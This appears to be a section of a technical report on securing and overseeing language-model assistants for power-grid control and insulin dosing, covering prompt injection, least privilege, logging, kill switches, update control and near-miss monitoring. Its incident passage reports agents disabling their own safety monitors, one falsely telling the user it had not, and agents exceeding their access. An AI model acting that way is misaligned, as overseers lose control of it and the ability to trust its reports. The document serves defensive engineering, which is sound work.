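A gate and a limit on proposals per hour protect the grid only while nobody tampers with them and the model can't change them. Engineers usually treat accidental failures as a matter of functional safety and deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity. Developers who follow IEC 61508 have to consider foreseeable security threats, but they take the methods from other standards. Separating the two fields works badly for a language-model supervisor, because text it reads can change what it does, and it may hold credentials that let it operate equipment.

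### How data becomes an instruction

A conventional control program keeps its instructions apart from its data. A false reading of the current in a power line may lead to a bad decision, but it can't give the program a new command unless the code has a bug, which the supplier can fix.

A language model receives the utility's instructions, the operator's question and any documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. Anyone who can write a maintenance note or a supplier's bulletin can therefore try to hide an instruction in it, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote, recommends filters and other controls on inputs but describes them as a partial remedy.

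If a filter stops 99% of hidden instructions, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse the one that worked. An attacker would also look for the catastrophic proposals that the gate misses, so a miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes is poor evidence of how often the gate would miss an attack.

The agencies also warn about the "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider manipulates into doing what the outsider has no permission to do. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions under the agent's valid account, which delays detection.

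*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario for a transmission grid. An assistant searches manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network. Someone compromises one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The scenario is hypothetical. A gate with its own measurements would stop many such actions, but it would not stop the assistant from giving a false answer about which line a repair crew is working on.

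### What the security standards assume

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The owner divides a plant into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and connects them only through conduits, channels that the owner controls. Each zone and conduit gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means, level 3 against skilled attackers who know control systems, and level 4 against similarly skilled attackers with large resources. These levels are based on the type of attacker, not on failure rates, so security level 3 is unrelated to SIL 3.

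NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) lists 14 of them, from CIP-002 to CIP-015. Four matter most for controlling what the assistant can reach.

| Standard | Some of its main requirements | Where it assumes fixed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Zones, conduits and a security level for each | Engineers can state in advance what each item in a zone needs to do |
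| CIP-004, personnel | Background checks and training before anyone gets access | Whoever holds an account is a person whose record predicts their conduct |
| CIP-005, network perimeters | Only permitted traffic crosses the perimeter, and the company can end a supplier's remote session | Traffic from the right sender in the right format is harmless |
| CIP-007, system security | Unneeded ports closed, protection against malicious code, logs of access | Harmful input is code, which a scanner can recognise |
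| CIP-013, supply chain | A plan for checking that software is genuine and for learning of its known vulnerabilities | A genuine copy does what the buyer expects, and the supplier can list its flaws |

Tom Alrich, who writes about the CIP standards, points out in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they neither permit nor forbid AI. Alrich opposes rewriting CIP-004 to give an AI agent the access of a vetted employee, arguing that nobody can audit a language model or permanently fix its faults. Alrich also argues that the grid needs 100% certainty, but no existing equipment provides that. The objection to treating a model as an employee is sound without this claim, since a background check has no meaning for a model.

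Alrich also argues that the CIP requirements don't cover a model that only advises an authorised person, because they apply only to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, and such a model can't. That is doubtful in a busy control room, because an operator who approves each proposal after 75 seconds could operate a breaker on bad advice well within 15 minutes. At the third rung, where the assistant sends the approved command itself, the exemption clearly doesn't apply.

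Even where the CIP standards apply, many of their protections cover only systems with a medium or high impact on the grid. Most operational technology on the grid is now outside those categories, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). The rules for low-impact systems are expanding and now include controls on suppliers' remote access, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. But a company running an assistant at a group of small wind farms could face much lighter rules than one running it at a large control centre.

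### Listing the inputs and tools

A utility can start by listing everything the model reads and everything it can do, with the name of whoever can alter each item.

| | Control-room assistant | Insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Line flows, breaker positions | Glucose readings |
| Text from vetted people | Switching procedures | The clinic's treatment plan |
| Text from others | Contractors' notes, suppliers' bulletins | The patient's messages, food descriptions from another app |
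| Tools that only read | Power-flow calculation | Glucose history |
| Tools that act | Generator set points | Pump settings |

Numbers can be false, as in Xia's experiments, but they can't contain instructions. The list should include how they are transmitted. NERC warns that utilities often send measurements over leased telephone or data lines, using protocols that neither encrypt the data nor check it for alterations.

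Some of the text that models read is easy to overlook. A model reads each tool's description before choosing a tool, and the six agencies report that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A tool's reply can also contain instructions. Staff may also consult a public chatbot that nobody approved, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. A utility that leaves such a chatbot off the list has no control over what the chatbot reads or what staff tell it.

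Designers can reduce the danger from outside text by using two models. The first has no tools. It reads the notes and fills in a form with the line number, whether a crew is present and when the work should end. Ordinary software checks the form and passes only those fields to the second model, which makes proposals. An instruction hidden in the notes could still make the form wrong, but it couldn't pass a command to the second model. The form would also leave out useful remarks, such as "insulator looks cracked, go easy on this line tonight".

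### Giving each tool the least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an account can do only what its task requires. IEC 62443 includes this principle in its access requirements. A relay has one function, so engineers can work out which permissions it needs. The permissions the assistant needs depend on what operators ask, so its designers may be tempted to give it access to everything in case a question requires it.

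The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, checking its permissions at every request and barring it from changing its own privileges. Checking only at start-up would let an attacker use permissions that should have lapsed.

Suppose the assistant's account can change the output of certain generators by at most 50 megawatts, four times an hour. It can then change output by no more than 200 megawatts in an hour, even if something it has read misleads it. The hazard analysis can use that figure as the worst case without estimating how likely an attack is. If a change of 200 megawatts could overload a line, the limit is too high. The control system has to enforce the limit, because other text could lead the model to ignore an instruction to stay within it.

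The pump should likewise accept only one change a day from the insulin agent, within the clinician's range. The agent's account should have no access to the low-glucose stop or the dose cap.

### Separating the networks

The model, the gate and the control equipment belong in separate zones. The control network can send measurements to the model through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data flow in only one direction. This fits the outward-only design that CISA and its partners prefer.

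If the assistant sends approved commands, it needs a conduit back to the equipment. That conduit should carry only a short message in a fixed format, with the equipment, the action, the amount and proof of approval. A firewall can check the sender and the format, but a dangerous proposal from the assistant would pass both checks, so the gate has to be on the conduit and examine the action itself.

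Sending data out is also risky because a network diagram helps an attacker plan. According to Mejia in *Grid Transformation*, a utility whose model is hosted by a supplier may be sending protected grid information to the cloud, where requirements in CIP-004 and CIP-011 apply. The CIP standards were not written for hosted control software, and NERC's roadmap recommends giving its project on cloud services high priority. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP compliance for cloud and emerging technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party environments.

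Utilities also monitor traffic inside their networks for signs of an intruder. NERC warns that monitoring tools can produce many ambiguous alerts if a company doesn't know what normal traffic looks like. A relay's traffic hardly varies, but the assistant may call different tools each time it answers a similar question, so its normal traffic will be harder to define.

### Logging and disconnection

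Software between the model and its tools should record every request and store the record on a machine the model can't write to. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates. When someone asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

CIP-007 logging is designed mainly to reveal intruders by recording logins, failed logins and malicious code. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction logs in correctly and runs no malicious code, so the log also needs to record the text the model read, the tools it called and the replies. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, in which any later change is detectable. But agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers miss what matters.

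Operators also need a switch that disconnects the assistant without its cooperation. The switch should block the assistant's network path, revoke its credentials and cancel any pending commands. The alarms, the gate and the stored fallback plans must keep working after the assistant is disconnected. A button on the pump could do the same for the insulin agent and start the fallback settings, so the patient would not need a working phone. CIP-005 already requires a way to end suppliers' remote sessions in the systems it covers, and a utility could build on that to cut off a hosted model.

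A supplier's monitoring is no substitute for limiting what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring detects a problem, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. OpenAI also advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and doesn't cover every type of request. There is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped, so a false alarm could leave operators without the assistant during a disturbance.

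### Incidents without an attacker

Agents can also get around safeguards when nobody is attacking them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a case discovered on 6 October, another agent migrating a program removed its monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

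Two OpenAI agents working on internal coding jobs interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Both had considered whether to preserve the monitoring. OpenAI thinks this might be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. It has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

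In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports. It reached both public and non-public files. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator.

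The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a smaller case, in which an assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not reverse all of the effects.

These incidents are good evidence that an agent with broad access may change a safeguard as it would any other setting, and that its own report can't replace an independent log. An assistant that could edit the gate's settings might relax a limit to match the training simulator, even if nobody intended harm. Least privilege would prevent this as well as it prevents an attack, because it limits the model's access regardless of why the model makes a request.

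These incidents are weak evidence about plant control. The agents worked with code and websites, and the two that weakened their monitoring could change the software involved. A model with no path to a protective relay, or to a gate on separate hardware, can't disable it that way. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the incidents without also knowing how many jobs the agents did. The closest parallel in a utility is probably a coding agent that maintains the assistant's tools or the gate, since it would have much the same access as OpenAI's agents.

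### What the standards would need to add

Security standards should treat the model as an untrusted user inside the system. It would have its own type of account, never inherit an operator's rights, and need authorisation for each action. Other software would check the model's output as carefully as it checks data from the internet. CIP-004 could define this account type separately from accounts for vetted people.

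IEC 62443 should treat any text that reaches a model with tools as a possible command. A contractor's notes would then need the same protection as the controls the model can operate, or would have to pass through a fixed form before reaching the model. CIP-013 should require suppliers to disclose the kinds of hidden instructions their models are known to follow. Supplier updates to the model raise separate problems under CIP-010, which covers configuration changes.

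Testers should try to make the assistant cause each hazard in the safety analysis, then report the worst result they achieved and the share of attempts that failed. For this, the safety and security teams would have to work from the same list of hazards, which few standards now require.

Some organisations prefer simpler limits. The International Society of Automation (2025), which develops the 62443 series with IEC, proposes "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control. The six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice excludes both the control-room assistant and the insulin agent. Such a rule is easy to audit, but it would also exclude an agent that can do no harm because other equipment limits its actions.

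Each restriction makes the model less useful:

- With one-way data, operators have to enter every command themselves. At a minute each, the 12 proposals in the earlier disturbance would take 12 of the operator's 15 free minutes, leaving almost no time to check them.
- With a 50-megawatt limit, the assistant can't carry out the large changes that an emergency may need, so operators would have to use a stored plan.
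- If the model has to run inside the utility's own network, the utility can't use models that suppliers offer only on their own servers.

The insulin agent loses the most from such limits, because the patient's messages are both its main advantage over a conventional algorithm and its least protected input. A maker could let messages lower the overnight insulin for one night but never raise it. That would prevent a hidden instruction or a misread joke from causing an overdose. But a patient with an infection may need more insulin and would have to get the increase from the clinic.

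## Controlling updates and monitoring the system in service

Test results apply only to the version of the assistant that the utility tested, so the utility also needs a way to control changes after approval. The British study of control-system incidents found a similar problem with conventional equipment.

### Why approval covers one version

Regulators approve a fixed version because they expect the product to stay the same after testing. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a review of how regulators handle changing AI systems, describes this as the assumption behind traditional validation. According to *AEGIS*, makers of devices with machine learning generally lock the model once a regulator has authorised it. In the EU, an update can trigger a new conformity assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost often leads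 makers to sell a model that never changes.

A maker can't lock a model that a supplier hosts and can replace or retire.

Retirement of a model is a problem even when the supplier gives plenty of notice. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that the median Traditional 510(k) took 170.5 days from receipt to decision. At that pace, six months' notice from the insulin agent's supplier would leave the maker about 12 days to test the new model and write the application. A Special 510(k), a shorter route for some changes to a maker's own device, took a median of 29 days. Lunit used one that quarter for a new version of its mammography model. But FDA generally reserves that route for changes it can judge by well-established methods, and no such method exists for a language model that sets insulin doses.

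### Impact analysis under IEC 61508 and IEC 62304

Under IEC 61508, a change starts with a written request stating the reason for it and the hazards it might affect. Engineers then do an impact analysis, tracing the change through the design to find every part it could disturb. If the responsible person authorises the change, the developer returns to the earliest affected stage of development and repeats the work from there. The standard highly recommends retesting the changed module at every SIL, and revalidating the complete system at SIL 3 and 4.

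Impact analysis saves work because most changes affect only a few parts of a system. An engineer who edits an alarm display can show that the edit doesn't affect a relay's timing. Nobody can do this for a new language model, since any of its answers may have changed. The developer would have to assume that the change affects everything the model does and repeat all the tests.

IEC 62304 uses similar steps for medical software and adds rules for software of unknown provenance. For each such item, the maker has to record the name, supplier and exact version, and plan for upgrades, patches and obsolescence. When an item changes, the maker checks whether the change creates a new hazard or weakens an existing protection.

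These rules work for an operating system with numbered releases, but not for a hosted model that the maker accesses through a general name. The supplier can point that name at a newer model, which leaves the maker with no exact version to record. An assessor could reasonably refuse such a design under the current IEC 62304.

### Configuration baselines under CIP-010

NERC's CIP-010 covers changes to the computers that run higher-impact parts of the grid. In the version known as CIP-010-4, the utility keeps a baseline for each system, which lists the operating system or firmware, the commercial and open-source programs, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. The process for a change has several steps:

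1. Someone authorises and documents any change that departs from the baseline.
2. Before the change, staff work out which security controls it could affect. For high-impact systems, they also test it away from the live system where that is technically feasible.
3. After the change, they check that those controls still work.
4. They update the baseline within 30 days.

For high-impact systems, the utility must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. These requirements are designed to find tampering and insecure settings, and they include no test of whether a program still gives good advice.

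### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get FDA's permission for future changes in advance. FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists the three parts:

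- The description of modifications states what the maker may change.
- The modification protocol states how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and what results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks.

The maker must carry out the changes exactly as planned, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses. Any change outside the plan may need a new application.

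Few device makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Only 72% of those plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for, which included a plan for notifying users. Use may be rising, since Innolitics found that 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%, referred to a PCCP.

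One update plan that worked was for Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data the developers had not used in training. The developers also checked that it did no worse than the original in subgroups of patients.

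Fibresolve's diagnoses can be checked as right or wrong, so its makers could reuse their original targets. The insulin agent's maker would first need an agreed measure of a good setting. The maker would also struggle to write the description of modifications, because the supplier has not built the next model yet. The guidance does not allow unrestricted model replacement. A realistic plan might cover clearer explanations, new languages and tighter dose limits, but not a new model.

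The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give.

### An update that changes no file

Suppose the control-room assistant runs on the utility's server but sends its queries to a hosted model. Whenever a line approaches its limit, the assistant proposes lowering a generator's output. On Monday night the supplier updates the model, and from Tuesday the assistant instead proposes opening a neighbouring line in one out of ten such cases.

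No file on the utility's server has changed, and the operating system, programs, ports and patches all match the baseline, so the next 35-day check finds nothing. The new proposals look like the old ones and are just as fluent. If the gate works, it blocks the dangerous ones, and those rejections may be the first sign that something has changed.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns utilities about this gap. It adds that a vendor can switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee can connect an approved tool to a new data source, without either change going through the utility's approval process. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* sensibly advises utilities to document, test and approve every change to a model under CIP-010, but they can do this only for changes they know about.

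CIP-010 could close much of the gap by adding the model's exact version, instructions, tools and data sources to the baseline. For a downloaded model, the utility could also record a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For a hosted model, the utility would have to trust what the supplier says about the version or run its own tests of the model's behaviour.

### What the remedies cost

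| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the version, so the supplier keeps serving the same model | Unannounced changes, if the supplier keeps its promise | Known faults remain, and the version lasts only until the supplier retires it |
| Run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on local computers | Unannounced changes and forced retirement | Hardware, specialist staff, and possibly a less capable model that nobody else will repair |
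| Run a set of tests before each change | Approving a version that is clearly worse | Engineers' time, and new secret scenarios as the old ones become known |

If engineers spend ten minutes reviewing each answer, a test of 3,000 scenarios would take them 500 hours. They can save most of that time by running the old and new versions on the same scenarios and reviewing only those where the answers differ. If the versions disagree in 5% of scenarios, the engineers have 150 to review, which takes 25 hours. This method would miss any error that both versions make, so it is suitable only if the old version has already passed a full test.

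Freezing a model also leaves its faults in place. Suppose the assistant makes 1,800 proposals in the 90 days it takes to test a new version. If the present version is wrong once in 1,000 proposals and the new one would halve that rate, waiting leads to about one extra wrong proposal. If the utility skipped the tests and the new version had ten times the present error rate, it would make 18 wrong proposals instead of about two. Waiting is the better choice unless the utility has strong reasons to expect an improvement.

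Waiting would lead to many more wrong adjustments in total for the insulin agent. With 10,000 users and the same error rates, a 90-day delay would cause about 450 extra. The maker should therefore have its tests ready before a new version arrives, and tighten the dose limits in the meantime.

The calculation fails if an attacker can trigger the fault. If someone publishes a hidden instruction that reliably misleads the old version, that version's average error rate no longer matters. The utility should then lower the assistant's authority the same day and test the replacement afterwards.

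### FDA's proposals on supplier updates

In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how a device maker should detect and respond to changes in a model that another company owns. Possible answers include contract terms and technical controls, according to Covington. The oversight under consideration ranges from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

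The most useful proposal is re-benchmarking, in which the maker would test the device again on the same abilities after a change, using the original competency test as a baseline. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists changes that could warrant this, including new models, instructions, safeguards or methods of looking up information. Re-benchmarking would suit a language model better than impact analysis does, because it measures what the device does without tracing the change through a design.

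FDA is also considering periodic re-benchmarking when nobody has reported a change. Lenz points out that under the present quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, so a device whose performance drifts without a design change can go without it. Lenz thinks the rules may need updating.

In 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to detect that a supplier had changed a model without notice. Suppose the agent answers the same 200 cases each night, and ordinary randomness changes 2% of its answers, but with a new model 6% change. An alarm that goes off at ten or more changed answers would have a 77% chance of detecting the new model on the first night, with two or three false alarms a year. But 200 cases are far too few to show whether the new model is more dangerous, so the maker could use the nightly test only to decide when to run the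 full one.

FDA's other idea is a voluntary master file for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. The supplier would give FDA confidential information about the model's design, training data, known failures and safeguards, and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the supplier to a capsule manufacturer that discloses its ingredients to FDA but not to the drug company that uses the capsule. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their devices are safe.

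A master file would help FDA more than it would help the insulin agent's maker, who has to design protections against failures that only the file describes. The file would be more useful if suppliers also had to send device makers the list of known failures and advance notice of each update.

### Whether suppliers would accept these duties

The Consumer Technology Association, whose members include leading developers of foundation models, argued in an April 2025 letter to FDA that these developers should not be subject to the agency's quality system rules. It also argued that FDA should look at performance results more than at training data (CTA, 2025). According to Innolitics, FDA refers to suppliers' "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics hopes that some will disclose anyway to attract medical customers.

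Utilities and device makers are small customers, but a supplier will probably agree to terms it can easily meet, such as a version number in every reply, notice before it retires a model, and a promise not to alter a pinned version. Hall Render also advises device companies to seek audit rights and help with incidents and contingency planning, which are harder to get. Suppliers seem least likely to accept inspections of their development process, liability for a patient's death, or a duty to keep one model running for the ten years or more that a control system may last.

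Hospitals and doctors don't want the responsibility either. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers are lobbying FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. If the supplier refuses and the doctor can't judge the model, the device's maker has duties it can't fully carry out. In that case the maker should use a model it can keep on its own computers, or give the model less authority.

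### What to record in service

The security log already holds the text the model read, the tools it called and the replies. Monitoring performance requires several more items for each proposal:

- the model's exact version
- the state of the grid or patient at the time
- the gate's decision, and how close the action was to a limit
- how long the operator took to respond
- the predicted effect and the measured effect

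Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the FDA's earlier advice that makers should watch for shifts in the data a device receives. A new wind farm, a new type of insulin or a change in how engineers word their alarms could make an unchanged model less reliable.

Makers and patients disagree about whether such monitoring should be compulsory. FDA asked for comments in September 2025 and received more than 100. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after a device goes on sale, while device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, sided with the companies, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Existing rules may be enough for a locked program that reads X-rays, but they are a poor fit for a component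 whose supplier can change it overnight.

### Counting near misses

If the assistant meets its target, it makes one catastrophic proposal in ten years. These proposals are too rare for the utility to detect a worsening trend by counting them, so it has to count related events that happen more often.

| Near miss | Control-room assistant | Insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| A check blocked the action | The gate rejects a proposal, and a detailed simulation confirms the danger | The dose limiter refuses an increase |
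| A person caught the error | An operator refuses a proposal, and measurements show the operator was right | A clinician reverses a setting at a review |
| Protection had to act | A relay trips a line soon after an approved action | The pump's low-glucose stop acts the night after an increase |
| The model missed something | An ordinary alarm reports an overload that the assistant did not mention | Glucose stays high for a week, and the agent changes nothing |

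The last row matters because an assistant can reduce its rejections simply by proposing less.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose the gate rejected 36 of the assistant's proposals during six months in shadow mode. Most were harmless proposals close to a limit. The utility therefore expects 6 rejections a month among about 600 proposals. If rejections occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each monthly count:

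*P*(*k*) = e⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ/*k*!

| Review if rejections in a month reach | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm that month if the rate doubles | If it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About one a year | 76% | 98% |
| 12 | One in 4 years | 54% | 95% |
| 15 | One in 60 years | 23% | 79% |

A threshold of 12 is a reasonable compromise, with a 90% chance of catching a doubled rate within three months. The utility can do slightly better by also counting rejections each quarter, when it expects 18. A quarterly threshold of 27 would catch a doubled rate 95% of the time, with a false alarm about once in nine years.

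A very low count of rejections also needs a review. If nothing has changed, the chance of one rejection or none in a month is under 2%, so such a month may mean the gate has stopped checking or the assistant has stopped proposing difficult actions.

Thirty-six rejections are consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 8 a month, so the utility should recalculate the thresholds as it collects more data. Storms will raise the count even if the model is unchanged, so the utility should compare each storm with earlier ones. It should also count repeated rejections with the same cause only once, because one wrong line rating could cause ten rejections in an afternoon.

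Rejected proposals that a detailed simulation confirms as dangerous need a separate, lower threshold. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous and the gate blocks nearly all of them, the utility expects 0.6 confirmed cases a month. Three or more in a month would occur by chance only about once in three and a half years. Neither count includes dangerous proposals that the gate wrongly passes, so testers still have to insert some deliberately.

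### When to withdraw authority

Some events, such as an unexpected version number, a log failure, or the loss of the gate's independent measurements, should automatically lower the assistant's authority before anyone investigates. A high rejection count is weaker evidence, so it should lead to a review within days, and to lower authority if the review can't explain the count.

An assistant that exactly meets its target still has a 10% chance of making at least one catastrophic proposal in a year, so a single one does not prove that it misses the target. The utility should still limit the assistant to informing operators until the cause is understood, because the consequences of being wrong are so large. Two in a year would be good evidence that the original safety case was mistaken, since the chance of that is below 0.5% if the assistant meets its target.

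Withdrawing the insulin agent is harder because so many patients use the same model. If its maker switched off 10,000 agents at once, each patient would return to the last settings a clinician approved, which expire after about 24 hours. At ten minutes a patient, clinics would have to complete nearly 1,700 hours of reviews within that day. The maker could instead bar the agent from raising any patient's insulin and return patients to manual settings in groups, starting with those at highest risk. The plan for this has to exist before the product goes on sale.

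### Who receives incident reports

| Where | Who reports | To whom | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grid | The utility | The Department of Energy, on form DOE-417, and NERC, under EOP-004 | Large losses of load and other major disturbances, some within an hour |
| US grid, cyberattacks | The utility | The grid's information-sharing centre and CISA, under CIP-008 | Reportable cyber incidents, within an hour of identifying them |
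| US medical devices | The maker | FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, normally within 30 days |
| EU medical devices | The maker | The national authority for medical devices | Serious incidents, within 15 days, or sooner after a death |

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk grid assistant will have to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority.

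Most of these reporting duties apply only after harm or a major disturbance. If the gate blocks a proposal that would have caused a blackout, the utility doesn't have to report it. FDA's rule on malfunctions is broader, but a malfunction is a failure to meet a specification, and nobody has written a specification for a good insulin setting. *AEGIS* notes that a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event, so FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it.

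A standard could require owners to report confirmed near misses, along with the model's version, to a body that shares the reports with all users of the same product. One control room is expected to have 0.6 near misses a month, too few to reveal a trend quickly. Thirty control rooms together would be expected to have 18, and a threshold of 27 would give a 95% chance of detecting a doubled rate in the first month.
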